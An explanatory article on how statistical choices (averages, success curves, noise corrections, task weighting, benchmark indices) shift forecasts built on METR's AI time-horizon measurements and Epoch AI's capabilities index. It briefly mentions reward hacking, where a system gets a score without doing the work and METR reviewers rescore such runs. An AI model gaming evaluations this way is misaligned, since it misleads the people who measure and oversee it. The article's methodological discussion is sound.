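# How statistical choices change forecasts of AI capability

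## How test results become a forecast

Forecasts of AI capability are estimates of what AI systems (language models and the agents built on them) will be able to do at a future date, or of when they will first manage a given kind of work. Some forecasters rely mostly on judgment. Others give a series of AI systems the same tasks, reduce each system's passes and failures to one number, plot those numbers against release dates and extend the line. Each step requires a statistical choice, such as which average to take or which curve to draw, and two analysts can get dates a year or more apart from the same test results.

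The best-known example comes from METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's measure, the time horizon. An AI system's time horizon is roughly the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing.

### Timing people and running AI systems

METR's tasks are self-contained software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity problems that a program can score. The shortest take a human a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. One of the longer tasks takes eight hours and involves speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics chips. Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks. METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 and increased the number that take a human eight hours or more,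 from 14 to 31.

To find out how long a task takes, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do it against the clock. For the 2025 paper they made more than 800 timed attempts, 2,529 hours in all. People differ in speed, so someone has to average their times. Suppose three people need 1, 2 and 12 hours:

- The mean is the sum divided by the count: 5 hours.
- The median is the middle value: 2 hours.
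- The geometric mean multiplies the values and takes the root, here the cube root of 24: 2.9 hours. One slow person pulls it up much less than the mean.

METR treats the geometric mean of the human times from successful attempts as the task's length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks had no usable human times, so METR used an expert's estimate instead. Long tasks lacked human times more often, and METR had them for only five of the 31 longest tasks in the enlarged suite.

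The AI systems then attempt the same tasks, usually six to eight times each, inside a scaffold (software that gives the system tools and manages its steps). METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail, which involves some judgment. For tasks with a continuous score, it sets the cutoff at human performance. On RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems, the cutoff is the average score that people reach in about eight hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reviewers also check suspicious runs for reward hacking, where a system gets the score without doing the work, and rescore them if necessary.

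### Fitting a success curve

AI systems fail more often as tasks get longer. For each system METR fits a success curve, which gives the probability of a pass at every task length:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the system completes the task and t is the task length. The fit gives h, the task length at which the system succeeds half the time (its 50% time horizon), and β, the slope. The larger β is, the more abruptly success falls off as tasks get longer.

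A logarithm turns equal ratios into equal distances. In base 2 it counts doublings, so log2 of 8 is 3, and the step from 1 hour to 2 is as long as the step from 8 hours to 16. The formula uses the natural logarithm, which differs only by a constant factor. The symbol σ stands for a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which is 0.5 at x = 0, about 0.88 at x = 2 and about 0.12 at x = −2.

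For a system with h = 60 minutes and β = 1, p is 50% on a 60-minute task because the two logarithms cancel. It is 80% on a 15-minute task and 20% on a four-hour task. With a shallower slope of β = 0.5, the system would have the same 50% horizon but would reach 80% only on tasks shorter than four minutes. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which puts real slopes a little below 1 on this scale.

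METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It fits each AI system separately and gives less weight to each task in a large task family, since similar tasks provide overlapping information. Other curves give somewhat different horizons. With this curve, METR estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025 and 11 hours 59 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

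The 12 hours in Opus 4.6's figure is how long the tasks take people, not how long the model can work unattended. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% describes success across a mixture of tasks, so the chance of success on a particular 12-hour task may be much higher or lower. METR reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it passed every attempt on about a third of the tasks, failed every attempt on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

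METR uses a bootstrap to put an error margin on a horizon. The analyst draws a new set of tasks at random from the old one, returning each task after drawing it, so some tasks come up more than once and others not at all. The analyst then refits the curve and repeats the process thousands of times. The range that holds the middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval. METR resamples task families, then tasks, then attempts. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The interval is that wide because the suite has few tasks hard enough for such a system to fail.

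A bootstrap cannot show whether the curve has the right shape, because it fits the same formula to every resample. To check the shape, an analyst needs a held-out test, which involves hiding some of the data, fitting the curve to the rest, and comparing its predictions with the hidden results. If the curve predicts a 70% success rate on a hidden task and the system passed four of eight attempts, the prediction was off by 20 percentage points. METR hides a whole task family at a time. Hiding single tasks would leave very similar ones in the data and make the test too easy.

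### From time horizons to a date

This is the first step that uses release dates. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, the success curves don't depend on them, so the exponential growth in METR's plot is a finding rather than an artifact of fitting those curves.

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each horizon against the date the developer announced the system, and fitted a straight line to the points. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means a constant doubling time, which they estimated at 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days. A rough check using only two systems gives a similar figure. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in February 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025. That is a factor of 3,300, or 11.7 doublings in 74 months, so one every 6.3 months. This is a little shorter than the fitted value because o3 lies above the long-run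 line.

If the doubling time stays constant, the wait for any target follows from counting doublings:

**months to target = doubling time × log2(target ÷ current horizon)**

A common target is a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. That is 13.9 times a 12-hour horizon, which makes it 3.8 doublings away (log2 of 13.9). Those doublings take about 15 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and about 27 if it doubles every seven. The months are counted from the release of the system with the 12-hour horizon, Opus 4.6, so the two forecast dates are May 2027 and May 2028.

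The same arithmetic roughly reproduces the forecast in the 2025 paper by Kwa and colleagues. o3's time horizon was 6.5 doublings short of 167 hours. At 207 days per doubling, the horizon would reach that length at the end of 2028, within the paper's range of mid-2028 to mid-2031. Starting from the fitted trend line instead of o3 gives a shorter current horizon and therefore a later date. Analysts have to choose whether "current horizon" means the horizon of the best system so far or the trend line's value today.

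Forecasters also use the identity to estimate the horizon at a given date. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, started from the longest horizon measured by then, about five hours, and assumed a doubling time of a little over six months, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours in case growth had sped up, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra did not take that number literally, but abandoned the forecast in March and guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure them.

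### Level and growth rate

An analyst must estimate two inputs to the identity, the current horizon and the doubling time. The current horizon is the level of the trend, the doubling time expresses its growth rate, and errors in the two affect the forecast differently. The table shows how long the horizon would take to reach a working month (167 hours) and a working year (2,004 hours), from a current horizon of 12 hours and from one of 6 hours.

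| Current horizon | Target | Doublings needed | Wait if doubling takes 4 months | Wait if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 167 hours | 3.8 | 15 months | 27 months |
| 6 hours | 167 hours | 4.8 | 19 months | 34 months |
| 12 hours | 2,004 hours | 7.4 | 30 months | 52 months |
| 6 hours | 2,004 hours | 8.4 | 34 months | 59 months |

Halving the estimate of the current level delays the forecast by one doubling time, whether that is four months or seven, however distant the target. Moving from a four-month to a seven-month doubling time multiplies the wait by 1.75, which adds about a year for the working month and nearly two for the working year. For distant targets, the growth rate therefore matters far more than the level, but uncertainty about the level can still matter more when the target is near. At a four-month doubling time, the low end of the confidence interval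 for Opus 4.6 puts the working month 20 months away, and the high end puts it 5 months away.

The growth rate is also measured more reliably than the horizons themselves. If METR picked unusually easy tasks, every AI system's horizon would come out too long by a similar factor. On a logarithmic scale, that raises the whole trend line without changing its slope. Kwa and colleagues give this as their reason for trusting the slope more than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found the same pattern after carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the analysis. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error as large as the spread between people shifted horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In the four-month example, the change in doubling time would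 move the forecast date by up to a month and a half, and the shift in horizons would move it by almost five months.

That reassurance applies only to errors that affect short and long tasks alike. An error that grows with task length changes the slope of the line. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced such an error by having stronger people attempt the harder tasks. The public data can't confirm or rule this out, but if it did happen, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and recent AI systems, whose horizons depend on them, would look weaker than they are.

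The distinction between an error in level and an error in growth rate also helps in reading METR's critics. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times longer than the companies' figures. If the error is only in level, a 33-fold gap is five doublings, which delays any forecast date by 20 months at the faster pace and 35 at the slower. Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon has been growing much more slowly than the extrapolations. If that holds up, the delay is longer for longer target horizons.

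### The headline trend in late 2026

METR now estimates that the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubles about every four months, compared with every seven months in its 2025 paper. The estimates differ largely because they use different AI systems and years to fit the trend. The current task length is much less certain than its growth rate. By May 2026 the best systems were too capable for the test to measure well, and METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours, a tenth of a working month, were unreliable.

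In November METR published an update with far longer and more open-ended tasks. In that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but AI systems remain weaker at tasks that call for judgment. When asked to design new evaluations for METR, the systems produced none that its staff considered useful.

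Many people rely on this trend. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, called METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. The International AI Safety Report uses the chart as a key reference, according to foxphilip's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. The *New York Times* has compared it to Moore's law, and Nguyen and Fithian say it helped prompt calls for a slowdown in AI development, including from computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and US senator Bernie Sanders.

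Some forecasters now put more weight on other evidence. The biggest reason the AI Futures Project moved its dates forward in November 2026 was a different METR study, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) turned that estimate into dates with several methods, most of which again extrapolated a fitted trend.

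## Averaging the human completion times

METR fits its success curve as if each task's length were known exactly, but each length is either the geometric mean of a few people's times or an estimate. A task typically has about four timed attempts, according to Nguyen and Fithian, and METR averages only the successful ones. Averaging differently or counting the failures would give different task lengths, and therefore different horizons, from the same records.

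### Which average to use

Suppose three people finish a task in 1, 2 and 8 hours. The arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) is 3.67 hours, the geometric mean is 2.52 hours and the median is 2 hours.

The arithmetic mean is the right summary for totals. A company that pays many such people to do the task should budget 3.67 hours for each, because it pays the slow ones for all their hours. The median describes the person in the middle, and one extreme value hardly affects it. But with so few attempts, it discards most of the data. If the slowest person had taken 3 hours instead of 8, the median would still be 2.

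The geometric mean suits times that differ by ratios, as when one engineer takes twice as long as another on both short and long tasks. In base-2 logarithms, the three times are 0, 1 and 3. Their average is 1.33, so the geometric mean is 2 to the power 1.33, or 2.52. The success curve also uses the logarithm of task length, so this average treats taking twice the usual time and taking half of it as equal and opposite errors. If the logarithms follow a bell curve, the geometric mean and the median estimate the same quantity, but the geometric mean needs fewer people to estimate it accurately. In a March 2026 research note for METR, Barry fitted such a distribution to repeated attempts at the same tasks and found that it matched reasonably well.

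That makes the geometric mean a sensible measure of how hard a task is. The case for it is weaker if the horizon is supposed to measure labour. In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa describes the horizon as the amount of human labour that an AI system can replace with a 50% success rate, and the arithmetic mean is a reasonable way to average amounts of labour.

The choice of mean matters less than the example suggests. Kwa estimates that the arithmetic mean would raise METR's averages by about 25%. The spread Barry measured between people implies a 26% increase for a task with four successful attempts. If every horizon rose by 25%, forecast dates would be earlier by about a third of a doubling time, which is less than six weeks if the doubling time is four months.

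Switching to the arithmetic mean would not change the length of a task that has only one successful attempt or only an estimate. It would lengthen tasks with several successful attempts, which are mostly short, and leave many of the longest unchanged. In the January 2026 suite, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is 6.5 doublings. Raising only the GPT-4 figure by 25% would remove a third of a doubling and make growth look about 5% slower.

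### Failed attempts and missing times

Leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter, because the people who finish tend to be the faster ones. For example, if two people finish a task in 2 and 4 hours and two others give up after 8 hours, METR's method ignores the two who gave up and gives a length of 2.8 hours, the geometric mean of 2 and 4.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for patients who outlive a study, includes failed attempts. It treats someone who stopped after 8 hours as evidence that the task takes that person more than 8 hours. The simplest version assumes that people have the same chance of finishing in every hour they work. Here, people worked 22 hours in total and finished twice, or once per 11 hours. Under that assumption, half of such people would finish within 7.6 hours, which is nearly three times METR's figure.

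METR left the failures out because, as Kwa explains, people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. The objection has some force. When someone goes home after three hours, we learn that the task takes more than three hours, but we learn much less if they were barely trying. The bias can also go the other way, since even survival analysis will make a task look too short if people quit when they realise they are stuck. Kwa accepts that using survival analysis to count the failures would increase the measured lengths.

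ErnestScribbler estimated that taking failed attempts into account raised AI systems' horizons by 28–47%, more than switching to the arithmetic mean would. That is roughly half a doubling, which would bring a forecast date forward by about two months at the faster pace.

People, like AI systems, fail more often on longer tasks, so an analyst can use their failures to fit a human success curve and find the task length at which an AI system becomes less reliable than people. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* finds that this length doubles every 1.9 months, against 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. The measure is extremely sensitive to small changes in the data, because two nearly parallel curves can cross almost anywhere. For Claude Opus 4.5 they crossed at 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* warns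 against reading much into that number. If people with good incentives did about twice as well on METR's longest tasks, the same calculation would give 35.9 minutes. METR gives human success rates little weight, arguing that its participants had weak incentives to finish long tasks.

When nobody attempted a task, or nobody succeeded, METR has no time to average and uses an estimate instead. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but the number of those with measured times fell from 6 to 5, so almost all of the added long tasks have estimated times. Estimates also change, and METR revised the human times of 26 tasks in the same update.

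Barry tested the estimates on tasks that people later completed successfully under timing. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of 4 of the measured length. Single timed attempts were only a little more accurate, with 80% within a factor of about 3, but by Barry's figures the geometric mean of four successful attempts would be within a factor of 1.7 80% of the time. The comparison may make the estimates look more accurate than they are, because estimates for tasks that nobody finished can't be checked this way.

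Longer tasks will make measurement harder still, because timing one person on a 100-hour task takes as many paid hours as timing 50 people on a two-hour task.

### How noise distorts the horizons

Random errors in task lengths don't cancel out among the tasks listed as longest, even though some tasks are listed as too long and others as too short. Suppose the suite holds 100 tasks that really take two hours and 10 that really take eight. If one estimate in ten is at least four times too long, which is about the error rate that Barry found, then ten of the two-hour tasks will be listed at eight hours or more, along with about half of the genuine eight-hour tasks. Two-thirds of the tasks listed at eight hours or more would then be two-hour tasks, and an AI system that can only do two-hour tasks would appear to do well on them. The 50% horizons of the strongest systems depend on the longest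 tasks, so these errors inflate them.

The effect on the 80% horizon is the opposite. A task listed at one hour may really take three, and a system that fails it is recorded as failing a one-hour task. Overestimates and underestimates of task length both make success appear to depend less on length than it does. The fitted curve is then too shallow and drops below 80% at too short a task length.

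When a system's 50% horizon is in the middle of the suite's range of task lengths, the errors on either side roughly balance. This helps explain why METR's original sensitivity analysis found that random noise, in Kwa's words, "had minimal impact on the results". The best systems of early 2025 had horizons of an hour or two. By March 2026 the best had reached the top of that range, and Barry said noise in the task lengths was the part of the analysis that felt least certain.

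Barry tried two checks. One capped task lengths at 8 hours, so a task listed at 20 hours counted as 8. This lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by 10–15% and had less effect on older systems and on 80% horizons. Some drop was inevitable, because shortening tasks shortens horizons. Some 50% horizons still exceeded 8 hours, which Barry takes as a sign that wildly overestimated long tasks don't explain them. However, the cap also shortens tasks that really do take 20 hours, and it doesn't correct a two-hour task listed at six.

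The other check was SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Nobody can remove the noise from the task lengths, but an analyst can add more and watch what happens:

1. Estimate how much noise the lengths already contain. Barry used the spread between people, divided according to the number of successful attempts, and a larger spread for estimated lengths.
2. Multiply each length by a random factor to add a known dose of noise, and refit the success curves. Barry did this 200 times for each dose.
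3. Fit a curve that relates the size of the dose to the change in the horizon.
4. Extend that curve backwards to the point where the noise would be zero.

Barry assumed that each equal dose of noise multiplies the horizon by the same factor. For Claude Opus 4.6, the result implies a factor of about 1.57 for a dose as large as the noise already present. Dividing by that factor lowers the 50% horizon by 36%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. The 80% horizon rises by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes.

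The effect of the correction depends heavily on the rest of the analysis. Across the success curves and task sets that Barry tried for Opus 4.6, it lowered the 50% horizon by between 3% and 39%. It also brought the estimates from different curves closer together. On the full suite, four versions of the curve gave horizons between about 8 and 12 hours before the correction, and between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes after it.

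This agreement is some reason to think that Opus 4.6's horizon was below 12 hours, but SIMEX cannot establish how far below. Its last step extends a trend into a region with no data, and the trend itself is imprecise. When Barry added as much noise as the data already contained, the 95% range of results ran from no change to a 150% increase. Barry judges overall that correcting for noise could lower the strongest systems' 50% horizons by about 30% (possible range 0–60%). The 80% horizons should perhaps rise by about 20% (range 0–50%). A 30% cut would roughly cancel the increase in the strongest systems' horizons that comes from counting failed human attempts.

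### Which errors change the growth rate

An error that multiplies every task length by the same factor, c, does not affect the doubling time. The success curve depends only on the ratio of horizon to task length, so multiplying both by c leaves it unchanged:

β(log ch − log ct) = β(log h − log t)

According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR's March 2025 post on the original results, even a tenfold error of this kind would change the arrival date by only about two years. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months at seven months each. With a four-month doubling time, the same error would change the date by 13 months.

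An error in the listed task lengths that grows with task length makes AI progress look faster or slower than it is. Suppose METR has the right length for one-minute tasks but lists 16-hour tasks at twice their true length, with the error growing steadily in between. The range from one minute to 16 hours is 9.9 doublings, but METR's listed lengths would make it 10.9. AI systems that cross this range would appear to progress 10% faster than they do, so a true doubling time of 4.4 months would look like 4 months.

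Kwa argues that such errors hardly matter for the long-run trend, because METR's tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, or about 13 doublings. A twofold error matters more over a short period with only two or three doublings. For example, METR's estimates are 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart in 2025. Those figures imply a doubling time of 3.7 months. If the second estimate were double the correct value because of overestimated long tasks, the doubling time would be 6.4 months. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with the caveat that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025, since most of the longer tasks have no measured times.

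METR's original work contains a likely example of this error. As a check, METR repeated its analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems for which annotators had estimated the human times. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reports a doubling time of under three months on these problems, less than half the main figure. METR's researchers suspected that the annotations caused the difference. If annotators underestimate the times for easy tasks more than for hard ones, early AI systems look weaker than they were and later growth looks too fast.

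Random noise also makes growth look faster, because it inflates only the newest horizons. Barry found that it made little difference to 50% horizons before Opus 4.5. The horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which gives a doubling time of 4.6 months. Cutting the Opus 4.6 figure by 30% raises the doubling time to 4.9 months, and cutting it by 60%, the largest cut in Barry's range, raises it to 5.5 months.

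ErnestScribbler found that doubling times change by less than 10%, which is the most direct evidence of how much all this affects the trend. The result held even when the analysis counted failures, and the analysis also allowed for small numbers of attempts and for tasks that no human completed. Including the uncertainty in the human times made the confidence intervals for horizons 14% wider, a modest change given that they already span a factor of two or more in each direction. No one has yet tested whether stronger people attempted the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check.

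## Choosing and weighting tasks and benchmarks

Once every task has a length, an analyst must still decide which tasks to count and how much weight to give each. In the March 2026 note for METR, Barry calls the mix of tasks the main source of uncertainty in time horizons, ahead of any choice about how to analyse the results. METR has only about 230 tasks to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, so a horizon depends heavily on which kinds of task are common at a given length. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) counted just 14 tasks of one to four hours in the original suite, although the best systems' horizons were in that range for much of 2025. Forecasters who combine whole benchmarks into one index must also decide which benchmarks to include and how to weight them.

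### Weighting by task family

METR's tasks belong to 79 task families, which contain between one and about 20 tasks each. An AI system that passes one task in a family tends to pass the others. Suppose a suite has one family of 16 tasks and four families with a single task each. An AI system passes all 16 tasks in the large family and fails the other four. Its overall success rate depends on the weights:

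- If every task has equal weight, the system passes 16 of 20 tasks, or 80%. This estimates its success on a random task from the suite.
- If every family has equal weight, the system passes one family in five, or 20%. This estimates its success on a random kind of task.
- If each task has a weight of 1 ÷ √(family size), each of the 16 tasks counts for a quarter. The large family then has a total weight of 4 against 1 for each of the others, and the success rate is 4 out of 8, or 50%.

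When METR fits success curves, it weights each task by the inverse square root of the number of tasks in its family. Nguyen and Fithian describe this as an intermediate between weighting all tasks equally and weighting all families equally, so the resulting curve doesn't give the success rate for a randomly chosen task or for a randomly chosen family.

Weighting every task equally is right if large families of related tasks represent common kinds of work. But a family in a benchmark may be large only because its variants were easy to write. Weighting every family equally avoids that problem, though it lets one odd task count as much as 16 related ones.

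The case for a compromise is that related tasks carry some new information, but less than unrelated tasks would. If the results of any two tasks in a family have a correlation of ρ, then n tasks carry as much information as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. The 16 tasks are equivalent to 16 independent tasks if ρ is 0, one if ρ is 1, and four if ρ is 0.2. Four is also the weight the square root gives them. Instead of choosing a weight in advance, Nguyen and Fithian fit a statistical model that estimates from the data how strongly results within a family are correlated.

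The choice of weights has mattered little for METR's results so far. Barry found that dropping the family weights changed time horizons by less than 10%, which would move a forecast date by under three weeks if the doubling time is four months.

### Leaving out the public tasks

About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so a developer could have trained an AI system on them, deliberately or by accident. To see whether this mattered, Barry recalculated the horizons using only the private tasks. Most 50% horizons moved by no more than 5–10%, some up and some down, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

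Almost all of that fall came from RE-Bench, the set of machine learning research problems, because all five of its tasks are public. Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5 on four of them. The success rate rose from 0% to 100% on one task, and from 25% to 100%, from 25% to 86% and from 50% to 100% on the other three.

Barry thinks the scores are legitimate, although a jump like that could be a sign of training on the tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench ones. The system also does unusually well on other optimisation problems like those in RE-Bench. If Barry is right, the seven-hour figure is the horizon for a different mix of tasks, with less of the work that Opus 4.6 is best at, rather than a correction of an error in the 12-hour figure.

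The difference between the two figures is three-quarters of a doubling, or three months at a four-month doubling time. The growth rate changes less. The doubling time from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Opus 4.6 rises from 4.6 months to about five, assuming GPT-4's horizon stays the same. But the effects of several choices can add up. When Barry used only private tasks and corrected for noise in the task lengths, Opus 4.6's horizon was 5 hours 20 minutes, less than half the headline figure and only just inside its 95% confidence interval.

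Dropping METR's 66 shortest tasks, a set called SWAA, changes the horizons Barry examined by less than 10%, but METR needs them to measure the oldest systems. In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa argues that it doesn't matter whether GPT-2's horizon is 0.5 seconds or 3 seconds, because the slope of the trend is similar. Calculated from GPT-2 and o3 alone, the doubling time is 5.4 months if GPT-2's horizon is 0.5 seconds and 6.7 months if it is 3 seconds. That difference is noticeable, but a line fitted to many systems depends much less on its first point.

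### Differences between domains

METR's suite mostly covers software and research tasks. To test whether the same trend holds for other kinds of work, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks. Many of these benchmarks publish only an overall percentage for each AI system, which is too little to estimate both a horizon and the slope of a success curve. For these, METR assumed the average slope from its own suite and found the horizon that would produce the published score. On METR's own tasks, this shortcut usually came within 25% of the full method. But on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, the true slope was much steeper than the assumed one, so the shortcut made progress look too fast.

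In software, maths contests and science questions, the best systems of early 2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its visual interface were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. That gap is five to seven doublings, so computer use was about two years behind. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months. Ten doublings take almost 17 years at that rate, but a little over three years at four months each.

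For some domains, METR could not calculate a meaningful horizon. On one video benchmark, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Video length is so weakly related to question difficulty that the fitted horizon would be more than 1,000 minutes, far longer than any video in the test.

These benchmarks probably overrepresent the areas where AI is improving quickly. Kwa says that METR mostly writes tasks that AI systems can't do yet but may be able to do in a year or two. If a program can score a task, developers can also use tasks like it for training. The 2025 comparison included little that resembles management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. It also included little physical work apart from driving. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5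 has a time horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

METR's November 2026 update added tasks that call for judgment. In one, according to Newsroom America, AI systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The more such tasks a suite contains, the less capable AI systems will look on average. Even a well-balanced average may be the wrong quantity for forecasting when AI could take over a whole job, because that date is likely to depend on the last skills AI systems acquire.

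### Mean, median and average rank

The simplest way to summarise several benchmarks is to average the scores. In this invented example, three AI systems take the same three benchmarks:

| AI system | Coding | Maths | Computer use | Mean | Median | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 40% | 30% | 55% | 40% | 2 |
| B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 2 |
| C | 60% | 55% | 5% | 40% | 55% | 2 |

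By the mean, A is best and C is worst. The median reverses the order, and the average rank makes all three equal.

The mean lets A's coding score make up for weak results elsewhere, which is reasonable if the benchmarks matter equally and one strength can substitute for another. The median uses only the middle score, so C's median would still be 55% if it had scored zero on computer use. Average rank ignores margins, so A's 35-point lead in coding counts the same as C's five-point lead in maths. It also depends on which other systems are in the table. Without B, A would beat C on two of the three benchmarks and come first. Ranks are particularly unsuitable for forecasting because the best system always ranks first, however much it has improved.

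Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, have compared algorithms on Atari video games. They typically rescale the scores on each game so that random play scores 0 and an average human scores 1. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) showed that the mean and median of these scores could lead to different conclusions. Two algorithms scored above 50 on the game James Bond. Across 55 games, that one result adds about 0.9 to an algorithm's mean, while playing every game at human level would give a mean of 1. Such outliers don't distort the median, but an algorithm can score zero on nearly half the games without changing it.

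Agarwal and colleagues proposed summarizing results with the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the scores from all runs of all games. One extreme game has little effect on it, and it is more precise than the median because it uses half the scores. On one set of 26 games, the median needed about 50 to 100 runs to be reliable, but most papers had used between three and ten.

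The choice of summary statistic can change how algorithms rank. A table in *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) includes two older algorithms, R2D2 and PPO. R2D2 has the higher mean (6.31 against 4.47), but PPO has the higher median (1.73 against 1.32) and interquartile mean (1.90 against 1.55).

Forecasters who use the interquartile mean must still decide how to weight similar tests. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses it, but first averages scores across the modified versions of each game so that games with many versions don't dominate. This gives every task family equal weight. The interquartile mean also discards the worst quarter of the results, which forecasters may care about most. Agarwal and colleagues found that newer algorithms typically improved on average but seemed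 to do worse on the games where they were still below human level.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

All these averages assume that every AI system took the same tests, which is rarely true over several years. Old systems score close to zero on new benchmarks, new systems score close to 100% on old ones, and often a system is never tested on a given benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research group Epoch AI, puts systems that took different benchmarks on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. It is similar to item response theory, a family of methods that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of test items together.

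The index uses the same S-shaped curve as METR, with a benchmark's difficulty in place of a task's length:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the capability of the AI system and D is the difficulty of the benchmark. If they are equal, the predicted score is 50%. The slope α sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability.

Two systems that share no benchmark can be compared through a third. Suppose α is 1 and three systems have these results:

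1. System P scores 50% on an easy benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty.
2. System Q scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 12% on a hard one. It is therefore 2 units above the easy benchmark and 2 units below the hard one, which puts the benchmarks 4 units apart.
3. System R scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. R is 4 units above P.

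A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 AI systems on 38 benchmarks, fewer than a fifth of the possible combinations. Like METR's success curves, the fit does not use release dates. Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks and requires at least four results for each system.

The zero point and unit of the capability scale are arbitrary. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Because these values are a convention, the 15% difference between them does not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable, and growth of ten points a year means little by itself. Growth rates on the scale can still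 be compared, so 14 points a year is twice as fast as seven, but equal steps on the scale may not be equal gains in anything else.

Epoch AI converts a score into the expected result on each benchmark for a system with that score. Scores can also be compared with METR's time horizons. When Epoch AI launched the index, about five points corresponded to one doubling of the horizon, so the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 corresponded to about four doublings. The uncertainty in a score can be as large as one doubling, as it is for OpenAI's o1-mini, whose 90% interval runs from 133 to 138.

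Since joining Epoch AI in May 2026 to manage the index, Barry has moved it to a Bayesian model, which produces a probability distribution instead of a single best estimate. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives the benefits as better-justified error margins and direct comparisons between AI systems.

### One number for many skills

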